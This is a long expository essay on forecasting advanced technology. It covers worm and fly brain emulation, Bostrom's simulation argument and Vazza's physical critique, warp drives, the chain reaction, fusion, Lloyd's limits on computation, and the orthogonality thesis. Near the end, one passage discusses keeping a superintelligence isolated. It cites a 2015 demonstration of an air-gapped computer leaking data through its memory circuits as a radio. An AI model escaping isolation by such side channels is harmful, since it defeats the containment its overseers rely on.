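The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 direct electrical junctions. The work took 15 years. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens.

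Simulating the worm's 302 neurons takes very little computing power, so somebody should have emulated it long ago if a wiring diagram were enough. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, models the animal from the channels in its cell membranes up to its whole body, and the simulated worm can crawl. But signals go only from the nerves to the body, so the nerves get no feedback from the worm's movements. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds that feedback, and its worm responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag.

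Real worms also learn to approach smells they associate with food and to avoid temperatures they associate with bad experiences. They sleep, and males leave food to look for mates. No model yet reproduces all of these behaviors.

In a third approach, researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the activity of a worm's neurons, and the predictions stay accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, not an emulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing what causes them. They compare it to training a language model on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

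The wiring diagram was not enough because it shows which neurons connect but little about the signals that pass between them. An electron microscope reveals few of the molecules that determine whether, and how strongly, a signal excites the next cell. Experimenters have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few kinds of the worm's membrane channels, so OpenWorm's builders borrowed values from other species. Even if only one yes-or-no fact were missing for each of the worm's 302 neurons, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible worms with the same wiring, so modellers need recordings of living worms to narrow them down.

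Some signals don't follow the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor.

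The scan was finished in 1986 and the simulation takes little compute, but interpretation, the step between them, is still incomplete. This is evidence that interpretation is hard, and it should lower r, the forecast given that emulation is possible, for anyone who thought a wiring diagram was most of what emulation required. The evidence would be stronger if more people had tried with the right tools. Nobody could switch on a worm's neurons with light until 2005, and nobody has yet recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

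The worm may also be an awkward animal to start with. Most of its neurons are thought not to fire in the sharp pulses that make other brains easier to model, and their small size makes them hard to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that snails or flies might be better choices.

### Flies, mice and the price of a neuron

In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and many colleagues published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 another group did the same for a male's brain and nerve cord, which connects the brain to the legs and wings.

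The fly's wiring has already proved more useful than the worm's. In one model of the whole fly brain, every neuron follows the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The connections come from the wiring diagram, and software estimates from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others. Even with so little biological detail, the model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. That is good evidence of scale separation for those circuits. But they run fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement, and the model doesn't include learning or hunger.

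Tracing has also become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 a neuron for the original worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The table applies the lower price to other animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Cost of wiring at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | $30,000 |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion |

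A study for the Wellcome Trust reached a similar figure for the mouse. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the study estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing mistakes. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that for small pieces of mammalian brain, correction now costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars. To map a human brain's wiring for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron. The images alone would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

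Computing power is less of an obstacle. A simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern chip can supply, although the model doesn't fit in that chip's memory. Moravec expected hardware to determine when human-level machines would be built, but the hardware for emulation has become available well before the necessary data.

The scarcest data are recordings of living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The record for mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and the signals blur pulses that occur in quick succession. Researchers can spend years scanning a dead brain, but they have to keep a living one alive, which limits how much light or how many metal electrodes they can put into it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that builders of mammalian emulations will have to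 infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using rules learned from worms, fish and flies, although this inference has not yet worked for the worm.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene expected something similar in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He thought builders would have to map the brain's structure and also record a great deal of its electrical activity, but could probably study the molecules in representative samples instead of mapping them all.

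Forecasts for brain emulation vary with the size of the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain simulation a matter of "when, not if", but likely a few decades away. The first forecast rests on falling prices and on working models of parts of a fly. The second also assumes that scale separation holds in human brains and that the rules learned from small animals apply to them, and nobody has tested either assumption.

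### "Emulate, then speed up"

Many people who expect emulation to matter for AI also say that once a brain runs on a computer, someone can run it faster. A copy of John von Neumann running a thousand times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

The philosopher David Kinney objected to this in an online discussion of long-range forecasting. He doubts that being able to imagine something shows that it is physically possible. People can also imagine getting an object to the speed of light and then making it go a bit faster, which seems possible to someone who doesn't know the physics. Kinney says "we just don't know" whether emulating a brain and speeding it up is like that or is perfectly coherent. He suggests it might fail because the brain does some of its computing inside its neurons, where an emulation would miss it, or because the physics of computation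 limits how fast anything can do what a brain does.

His complaint about imagination is right, but this case rests on more than imagination. Signals in the brain travel at perhaps 10 metres a second, so one takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres. In an emulation running a thousand times faster, the same signal would have to arrive within 10 microseconds, in which light travels 3 kilometres. At a million times faster, it would have to arrive within 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels only 3 metres, so a computer the size of a building would be too big. The speed of light therefore limits how fast an emulation can run, but that limit is far above the speed of a brain. In 2005 engineers ran a detailed model of a single motor neuron on a special chip at four times the speed of the real neuron.

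Energy and memory may limit an emulation's speed sooner. If an emulation drew a megawatt at normal speed, running it a thousand times faster on similar chips would take about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Moving data between chips is already a bottleneck for simulating mammalian brains at any speed. If an emulation has to track individual molecules, it may not reach even normal speed. Kinney's doubt then depends on scale separation, which experiments can test. It would be odd if the laws of physics allowed a slow emulation but ruled out a fast one.

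He makes a better argument in the same discussion. If P and NP differ, the time needed to work out what a large set of beliefs implies about probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs, at least in the worst case. A thousandfold speed-up would then let the copy of von Neumann handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time. This limit matters less to an employer, since most research doesn't consist of worst cases.

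### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom's other argument, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), needs emulated people to be conscious as well as competent, because it counts observers. It assumes that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for example synapse by synapse. Chalmers could set aside the question of consciousness when he was forecasting what machines would do. Some philosophers reject Bostrom's assumption, and his argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

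He imagines a "posthuman" civilisation, one that has acquired most of the technologies that known physics allows. It could run ancestor-simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of its forebears. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor-simulations.
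3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For each original history there are then f_P × f_I × N simulated ones. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

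f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

The table shows the result if one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those is interested.

| Simulations run by each interested civilisation | Fraction of people who are simulated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 million | 99% |
| 1 billion | 99.999% |

The argument therefore depends on N being enormous. If it is, the last fraction can be small only if f_P or f_I is close to zero, which gives the three alternatives.

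The assumption about equal numbers of people matters too. Suppose that 99 civilisations in a hundred die out after a trillion people have lived in each, while the hundredth becomes posthuman after only a billion and simulates its own history a thousand times. The formula gives 91 per cent as the share of people who are simulated, but the true share is 1 per cent, because there are only a trillion simulated people and about 99 trillion real ones. A large enough number of simulations would overcome this difference, and a million would bring the true share to 91 per cent. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki also published a patch for the argument in 2011.

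Bostrom usually describes the first alternative as extinction, but he allows that a civilisation might also stay near our level for a long time. If planet-sized computers are physically possible but too hard for anyone to build, the first alternative is true even if no civilisation goes extinct.

### From computing power to a credence

Bostrom supports a large N with a calculation. About 100 billion people have lived, for an average of perhaps 50 years, and there are about 30 million seconds in a year. He allows 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. He gives the total as roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, although his own inputs multiply to about ten times that:

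10¹¹ × 50 × 3 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁷

The mistake doesn't affect his argument. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of human history in 15 millionths of a second. Even at 10²¹ operations a second for each brain, a figure Carlsmith thought unlikely to be too low, the simulation would take about a seventh of a second.

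The estimate for a planet-sized computer assumes only designs that people already understand, though these include molecular machinery of the sort Drexler proposed. It is a possibility argument, so it gives the number of simulations a civilisation could run, whereas N is the number it does run. A civilisation with that much computing power might simulate its history once and use the rest of the power for something else. Bostrom puts such cases under the second alternative and finds it hard to believe that they are nearly universal, since plenty of people today would run ancestor-simulations if they could. At full capacity, a single planet-sized computer could run two trillion histories a year. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred became posthuman, and each of those interested in ancestor-simulations used such a computer for a year. Simulated people would then be in the minority only if fewer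 than one in ten billion posthuman civilisations were interested.

This is a strong point if posthumans' wishes resemble ours, but nobody has any data on what posthumans would want. Bostrom admits that their wishes might differ, because the simulations may have no scientific value for such clever beings, who may have better ways of enjoying themselves. Posthumans might also ban the simulations because running them would cause suffering.

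Even someone who knew f_sim would need a rule for turning it into a credence. Bostrom's rule is that if a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you can't tell from your experience whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be x. He draws an analogy with genetics: if 30 per cent of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects, and you haven't been tested, you should be 30 per cent confident that you carry it.

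This rule is weaker than the Self-Sampling Assumption, discussed earlier in connection with the evolution of intelligence, because it covers only people who can't tell which group they belong to. Some critics still object that we might be an early generation, living before anyone has built a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom replies that if everyone who could say this did say it, nearly all of them would be wrong. That seems right if the simulations will eventually exist, but it doesn't help show that they will. He also concedes that in an infinite universe the fraction of simulated people has no definite value, so the argument would need some measure of density instead.

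The conclusion is that one of three things is true, and it doesn't favour any of them. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly between the three. In 2025 he said only that the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability". Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* puts the chances at about 50–50. These estimates reflect how little anybody knows about f_P and f_I. They don't come from the formula or from Bostrom's rule about observers, which he says does not apply to hypotheses in general.

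### What it would take to simulate the Earth

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza tried to settle the matter with physics. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from two limits. The amount of information that a region of space can hold depends on the area of its surface, and erasing one bit of information takes at least

kT × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the computer. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. He applies these limits to three simulations.

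| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Minimum energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth, more coarsely | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains only about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, so the first simulation is impossible. Just starting the second would use up the mass of a whole star cluster.

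The third is more interesting. Its smallest detail is the wavelength of the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected. Neutrinos pass right through the Earth, so Vazza reasons that a simulation must have this resolution all the way down. The Sun gives out enough energy to start it in about two minutes. But the simulation would have to advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and even a black hole, the fastest computer that physics allows, would need between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds to simulate one second. That is between about one million and 100 million years. (Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, but it comes to 1.3 million.)

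Vazza and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate very different things. Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second. Simulating the brains of eight billion people takes at most 8 × 10²⁶ by Bostrom's figures, which is smaller by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. Vazza is right that nobody with our physics can run a simulation if it must include every part of the planet, but his calculation hardly matters if the simulation needs little more than the brains.

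### Skipping the detail

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible". He thought a simulation needed only enough detail to stop its inhabitants from noticing anything odd. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, treat distant stars as points of light, and fill in microscopic things when someone looked at them. In his FAQ, he says critics who demand a full simulation, including Vazza, "miss the point".

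Cannon (2025) makes much the same reply in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, as do Edge and Brown (2026) in a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown's own account of their commentary, compares the simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without modelling the molecules of either.

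Vazza anticipated this. He accepts that physics can't rule out a simulation of one person's brain in which everything else is a detailed hallucination. But he argues that many people can share a consistent world only if the computer keeps a consistent model of it, and that once they start doing experiments, the model soon has to cover the whole planet.

He asserts this growth without demonstrating it, and his own example suggests otherwise. Physicists know that a neutrino has crossed the Earth only from a detector's readings, and a computer could make up plausible readings without simulating the neutrino's passage. Some results are harder to fake, though. If a simulated mathematician uses a computer to factor a huge number, she can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, so the simulation has to find the real ones. Bostrom concedes that a simulation may have to run its inhabitants'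 computers properly. In 2003 he thought that simulating the computers of the day would add a negligible amount of computation, but he noted that as people build more and faster ones, simulating the machines might eventually take more computation than simulating the brains.

Bostrom suggests that the simulators could, as a last resort, edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake, or rewind the simulation and try again. If so, almost no experiment could refute the simulation hypothesis, but an ordinary-looking world is also no evidence for it.

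The other reply is that the computer running our world may obey different physics. Vazza agrees that his limits would not apply then. He drew a million sets of physical constants at random and found some that would make simulating the coarse Earth feasible, though they differ from ours by many powers of ten. But if the simulators' physics is unknown, the estimate of 10⁴² operations a second doesn't apply to them either. Bostrom answers that if we are simulated, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, we can trust our own physics and the argument holds. This preserves the claim that one of the three alternatives is true, but leaves the odds between them as uncertain as before.

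Vazza (2026) replied to Edge and Brown in an April post on Mastodon, standing by his paper and saying he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. Bostrom thinks indirect evidence could still change the odds. It would count strongly against his first two alternatives if people ran ancestor-simulations, and it would favour the first if they found a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation.

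## What physics permits: warp drives, chain reactions and the limits of computing

Bostrom's planet-sized computer and Vazza's black hole are machines that known physics seems to allow but that nobody knows how to build. Physicists have described many others. The nuclear reactor was once one of them, and reactors now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. The warp drive, which would carry a spaceship faster than light, is still only theoretical.

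### Choosing the geometry first

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves space and time. Leaving out some constants, the theory's central equation is

G = 8πT

where G describes the curvature and T describes the matter and energy that go with it. Physicists usually start with the matter and solve for the curvature, which is hard. But they can also write down any geometry they like and work out what matter it requires. This takes only routine calculus, and nearly any smooth geometry gives an answer. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, point out that almost everyone who designs warp drives works in this direction.

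A person can do the same with a bank account. She can draw a graph in which her balance reaches a billion dollars by Friday, then subtract each day's balance from the next to find the deposits she would need. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that she can get the money.

Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, drew a bubble of flat space with a ship inside. Space contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it, so the bubble can move at any speed while the ship floats at rest in the middle. The ship never overtakes light in its own neighbourhood, because the bubble carries light along too. If the bubble accelerates at a rate a for half of a journey of length D and slows down for the other half, the trip takes

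2√(D/a)

To reach a star four light years away in one year, the bubble would accelerate at more than 15 times Earth's gravity and briefly travel at eight times the speed of light. The passengers would feel no acceleration, and their clocks would still agree with the clocks at home.

Alcubierre then calculated what the bubble would have to consist of. Its energy density, as measured by observers drifting freely through it, is

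−(1/8π) × (v²ρ²/4r²) × (df/dr)²

where v is the bubble's speed, r is the distance from its centre, ρ is the distance from the line of travel, and f falls from 1 inside the bubble to 0 outside. Everything after the minus sign is a square, so the density is never positive. The bubble's wall therefore needs negative energy, which means less energy than empty space has. Quantum theory does allow a little of this, as Alcubierre noted, for instance in the narrow gap between two metal plates (the Casimir effect). With plates of one square metre set a thousandth of a millimetre apart, it amounts to minus the mass of about three hydrogen atoms.

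### How the estimates fell

Quantum theory also seems to limit negative energy. The more of it there is in one place, the more briefly it can last. In 1997, Pfenning and Ford used such a limit in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* to show that the wall of a warp bubble moving at about the speed of light could be no more than roughly a hundred Planck lengths thick. A Planck length is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than anything physicists can measure.

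Halving the wall's thickness doubles the total energy it needs, because f falls twice as steeply, which gives four times the energy density in half the volume. For a bubble with a radius of 100 metres, Pfenning and Ford calculated about 6 × 10⁶² kilograms of negative mass, roughly ten billion times the mass of the visible universe.

Two years later Van Den Broeck, in *A 'warp drive' with more reasonable total energy requirements*, reduced the energy required to the equivalent of about the mass of the Sun. His bubble is about the size of an atomic nucleus on the outside, but space expands inside it to form a pocket 200 metres across. The estimate had fallen by 32 powers of ten in two years, but nobody had built anything. Van Den Broeck denied that his design was realistic. Its peak density is nearly 10⁹⁴ kilograms per cubic metre, and some of its features are only about ten Planck lengths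 across.

The quantum limit may not be as general as these calculations assume. *Counter example to a quantum inequality* describes a simplified two-dimensional universe in which a limit of this kind fails, and argues that warp drives may not need such enormous energy densities. But the energy would still have to be negative, and even for a wall one metre thick, Pfenning and Ford's formula gives an amount equivalent to about half the mass of the Sun.

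Finding the negative energy would not be enough either. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, say that nobody has proposed a way to create Alcubierre's bubble, even with the material in hand. Once the bubble moved faster than light, the crew couldn't steer it because no signal from them could reach its front. The bubble also would not hold together by itself, and *What no one has seen before* (2024), which simulates the collapse of a warp bubble, reports that no known kind of matter would keep it stable.

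### Drives without negative energy

Bobrick and Martire argue that every warp drive is a shell of ordinary or exotic matter coasting at a constant speed, so it still needs an engine. They also show that a shell moving slower than light can exist without negative energy.

*Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024) presents the most detailed design of this kind, a hollow ball with an inner radius of 10 metres, an outer radius of 20 metres and 2.4 times the mass of Jupiter. It differs from an ordinary heavy shell in that light takes 7.6 billionths of a second longer to pass through it in one direction than in the other.

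The table compares the designs. Positive numbers mean ordinary mass, and for scale, the Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms.

| Design | Mass needed (kg) | Faster than light? |
|---|---|---|
| 100-metre bubble with Pfenning and Ford's thin wall | −6 × 10⁶² | Yes |
| The same bubble with a one-metre wall | −1 × 10³⁰ | Yes |
| Van Den Broeck's pocket | −2 × 10³⁰ and +5 × 10³⁰ | Yes |
| Fuchs and colleagues' shell | +4.5 × 10²⁷ | No |

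The shell in the last row would be more than half a million times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Fuchs and colleagues suggest using a larger shell to make the material less extreme. If the mass grew in proportion to the radius, a shell as dense as an atomic nucleus would have a radius of about 16 kilometres and almost twice the mass of the Sun. Their design cannot travel faster than light, and they do not yet have a solution for speeding it up.

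Erik Lentz claimed in 2020 that a drive could go faster than light using only positive energy. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) calculates the matter directly from his geometry and finds regions of negative energy. Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in the literature and deny that the shell proposed by Fuchs's team solves Einstein's equations. That objection may not rule out the shell, because the team recalculated the matter from the final geometry, much as Alcubierre had. But even if the objection were answered, the shell would still need a suitable material and an engine. Barzegar and colleagues think warp drives are useful as thought experiments for understanding relativity, which seems a fair description of what Alcubierre achieved.

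Traversable wormholes, which are tunnels between distant places, have a similar problem. *Obstructions to Traversable Wormholes in Einstein-Dirac Theory* (2026) explains that any such tunnel needs energy that is negative on average along the path of light through it. In *Humanly traversable wormholes*, Maldacena and Milekhin (2020) found a version that a person could survive, but they had to assume an unseen family of particles with the right properties. A traveller could cross much of the galaxy in under a second by her own clock. But tens of thousands of years would pass outside, and light travelling outside the wormhole would still arrive first.

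### What an observer could have known in 1933

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to Today in Science History, he said there that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford against the common view that he was a great scientist who lacked imagination, because he was discussing what happens when an accelerator fires protons at atoms. A proton that entered a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, perhaps 30 times the energy the accelerator gave it. But only something like one proton in a hundred million got in, so the experiment returned about a three-millionth of the energy it used. Rutherford was right about that method, but he spoke as if he had ruled out every other method too.

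Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of another method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four. After 80 rounds a single neutron would have become about 10²⁴, so the energy needed to produce the first one would hardly matter.

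Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and his early candidates, such as beryllium, were wrong. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Within months, several laboratories showed that a split releases more than two neutrons on average. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

No law known in 1933 clearly ruled out either Szilard's chain reaction or Alcubierre's warp drive, but the only crucial fact Szilard lacked was which element could multiply neutrons. There were about 90 elements to try, and a laboratory could test each one with a neutron source and a counter. Alcubierre's ship needs a supply of negative energy and ways to shape it into a bubble, keep the bubble stable and steer. If each of these four requirements had an independent one-in-ten chance of being met, the chance of meeting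 them all would be one in 10,000.

Szilard's plan also used only neutrons and ordinary elements, whereas the ship needs a substance that nobody has ever produced in bulk.

Physicists could measure how close they were to a chain reaction by using k, the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's group measured a k of about 0.87 in a trial pile of uranium and graphite in 1941, and reached 1 the next year with purer materials and a better arrangement. The nearest thing to a partial success for the warp drive is the Casimir effect between metal plates. With one-square-metre plates, the effect would have to be about 10^56 times larger to supply the negative energy for even Van Den Broeck's design.

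None of this would have justified confidence in Szilard's idea in 1933, because a suitable element might not have existed. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that slow neutrons split easily, and it decays faster than the rest. In two billion years its share will be about 0.14 per cent, too little for a reactor like Fermi's. A sensible observer might have given Szilard's idea a one in ten chance of working and the warp drive less than one in a million, then raised the chance for Szilard's idea to well over half in early 1939.

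### Fusion and the Sun

The Sun proves that light nuclei can fuse and release energy, and hydrogen bombs have shown since 1952 that people can make them do it. Neither is much like a power station. The Sun's core produces about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. To get a gigawatt of heat, an engineer would need a cube of it about 150 metres on a side, at some 250 billion times the pressure of our atmosphere. The engineer would need equipment to create that pressure, which the Sun's gravity provides.

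Engineers therefore use a faster reaction between two heavy forms of hydrogen. Many heat the fuel to about ten times the temperature of the Sun's core and hold it with magnets, while others crush it with lasers. Studying the Sun doesn't help them much with designing the magnets, finding a wall material that can withstand the neutrons, or making the electricity cheap enough to sell.

Fusion power looks promising when judged by the clues that were available for the chain reaction. It needs no unknown matter, and researchers can measure their progress by comparing the energy that comes out with the energy that goes in. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of fuel that it had hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time any laboratory had got more energy out of the fuel than it had delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn about 300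 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1 per cent of the electricity it used.

The clues also don't reliably indicate when a technology will arrive. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Someone who compared fusion with the warp drive that year would have been right to think fusion more achievable, but might still have expected fusion power too soon.

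### The kilogram computer

People who expect AI to go far beyond human intelligence sometimes point to the physical limits on computing, which are extremely high. The best-known figure comes from a paper of 2000 by Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to a clearly different one, and the minimum is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

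2E/(πħ)

operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc², so the limit for a one-kilogram laptop is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain. A floating-point operation is more complicated than one of Lloyd's operations, but even if each took 10,000 of Lloyd's, the limit would be more than 10³⁰ times Carlsmith's estimate.

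To reach the limit, though, the laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one mistake in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each nucleus, which might perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. He offers "no guarantee" that anyone will reach the limits.

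Lloyd noted in the same paper that if chips kept improving at the same rate, they would process information at the scale of single atoms within two decades. Two decades later, in 2020, ordinary chips still used many thousands of atoms for each bit. His bound still held, but nobody could have used it to predict that the trend would fall short.

### Landauer's limit and the brain

Rolf Landauer's limit, which Vazza used, is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and it seems closer to engineering. Experimenters confirmed it in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021). At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that a nerve impulse uses 7.8 billion times as much, which suggests that brains operate far above the limit.

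But the comparison depends on how much computing the brain does with that energy. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, and concludes that the brain's computing uses 1.26 times the minimum energy. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same calculation gives about 8,000 times the minimum. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Anders Sandberg warns that people can get "any answer you want" if they start by assuming a number of operations.

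The limit doesn't apply to every computer either. Lloyd explains that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation without erasing information, although correcting errors still uses energy. Today's chips also lose most of their energy in other ways. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a simple arithmetic operation, which is 50 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Fetching a single bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the operation.

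So neither limit stops machines at the level of the brain. Anyone who thought brains were the best physics allows should change their mind. But a limit of 10⁵⁰ operations a second is equally consistent with the best one-kilogram computer ever built doing 10²⁰ operations a second and with it doing 10⁴⁰. More operations also don't guarantee more ability. At Lloyd's limit, the laptop would still need about 6 × 10⁶¹ years to check Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations of chess.

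### Physics that nobody knows yet

Some people suggest that a superintelligence might overcome such limits by using physics unknown to us. The history of science gives this some support. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, because he knew of no fuel that could last longer. He added that this might be wrong if there were unknown sources of energy. Such sources did exist, and the Sun has lit the Earth for about 4.5 billion years.

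Physics is incomplete, since nobody knows what dark matter is made of or has a tested theory of quantum gravity. Proofs of impossibility can also have gaps. Hossenfelder mentions a theorem that restricts the possible symmetries of nature. Physicists found a loophole in it, which became the basis of supersymmetry, a large research field. A mind much better than ours might find more such loopholes.

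But new theories have to agree with the old ones wherever experiments have already tested them. Relativity didn't change how engineers build bridges. Kelvin's and Rutherford's errors both involved the nucleus, which nobody in Kelvin's day knew existed and which physicists had only begun to explore in 1933. The remaining gaps in physics mostly concern conditions that are very hard to create, or particles that barely interact with anything. Physicists needed a collider 27 kilometres around to find the Higgs boson in 2012, and the particle decays so quickly that nobody has found a practical use for it. A superintelligence would presumably need expensive experiments too.

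New physics can also remove possibilities. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, but relativity introduced one in 1905. Maldacena and Milekhin could invent whatever particles their wormhole needed, and a traveller using it still couldn't reach her destination before light travelling outside it.

The case against seems stronger, at least for the next few decades. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that undiscovered physics exists. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that any of it would be useful with equipment people could build, and a 10 per cent chance that an AI would then find and exploit it within 20 years. The chance of all three is about 0.5 per cent. Pointing out that physics is incomplete can raise only the first number, which is already 99 per cent.

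A better argument is that a superintelligence could find new uses for physics we already know. Einstein published the principle behind the laser in 1917, but Theodore Maiman didn't build the first one until 1960. An AI that could get from principle to working device in months would surprise people without needing any new physical laws. This is the first concern for anyone trying to keep such a system isolated. In 2015 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that a computer with no network connection could send data to a nearby phone by using its memory circuits as a radio transmitter, which relies on physics known since the nineteenth century.

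## Possible goals and likely goals: the orthogonality thesis

Whether anyone needs to isolate a superintelligence depends on what it would try to do. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He used it to argue against some people's expectation that a superintelligence would be good because it would understand ethics better than we do.

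A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. So a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, or of making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

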